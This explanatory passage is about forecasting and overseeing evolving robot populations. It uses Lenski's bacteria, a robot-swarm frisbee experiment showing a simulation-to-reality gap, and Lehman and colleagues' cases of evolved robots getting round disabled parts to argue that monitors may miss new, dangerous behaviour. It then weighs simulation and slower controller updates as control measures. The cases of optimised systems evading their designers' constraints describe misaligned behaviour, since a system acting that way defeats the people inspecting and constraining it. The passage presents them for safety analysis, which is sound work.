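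Lenski's laboratory had frozen samples of its bacteria at intervals, so researchers could restart evolution from earlier points. The ability to feed on citrate evolved again only from later samples, which suggests that earlier mutations had made it more likely. Someone monitoring the bacteria before the ability appeared would have seen nothing unusual.

Building 30,000 generations of 100 robots would take about 4,100 years at two robots a day. Controllers evolving at 12.2 seconds per generation would go through the same number of generations in just over four days. Such a small population would test far fewer mutations than Lenski's bacteria did, so a rare combination might still take much longer to appear.

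The 20 runs by Jones and colleagues show a similar pattern on a small scale. Simulated performance improved in every run, but the swarms moved the frisbee in many different ways. A forecaster could have predicted the improvement but not the method, and the method may be what matters for safety.

The same experiment shows how the reality gap limits forecasts. By the end, the average score in simulation was 0.21, where 1 would mean that the frisbee moved at a robot's top speed in the right direction. In the last two minutes, the real swarms averaged 0.085, and in four of the 20 runs the frisbee moved the wrong way overall. Because two minutes is a short measurement, Jones and colleagues found a statistically significant difference in only two individual runs, but the shortfall over all 20 runs is too large to be explained by chance. It occurred even though the researchers had tuned their simulator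 against real robots and added noise to cover its errors. A forecast many generations ahead would also have to predict which robots were selected at each step, so its errors could build up.

Another limit is that existing parts can take on new functions. The citrate-eating bacteria already had a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but normally used it only without oxygen. A copying error placed a second copy of the gene beside a genetic switch that is on when oxygen is present.

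Lehman and colleagues describe similar cases. In one project, researchers disabled a robot arm's gripper so that it could not open or close, expecting the arm only to push a small box around. The search found movements that struck the box so that it forced the gripper's fingers open and wedged between them, which let the arm carry it. In another, a team searched for ways a simulated six-legged robot could walk with each foot on the ground for different fractions of the time. The team thought that walking with no foot touching the ground was impossible, until the robot turned over and walked on its elbows. An inspector would have been wrong to approve either robot because a part was disabled or a movement seemed impossible.

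Simulations can still reveal some of these surprises before anyone builds a robot. A centre could copy its current population into a simulator, run it forward a hundred times, and look for dangerous behaviour. If ten runs produced robots that climb fences, staff would have a reason to raise the fences, even if they did not know whether the real population would do the same. If no runs did, the chance of such robots could still be as high as 3% by the 3/n rule, and that limit would hold only if the simulator were accurate.

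A forecast is useful only if it leaves time to act. Looking one generation ahead gives staff 50 days' notice of new bodies but almost no notice of new controllers, which change every two minutes. People can, however, decide how often robots may install new controllers. If a fleet accepted them once a week, staff could spend the week simulating the candidates, reading the most common ones and testing a few on real robots. But the fleet would then take a week to adapt to anything new in its surroundings.
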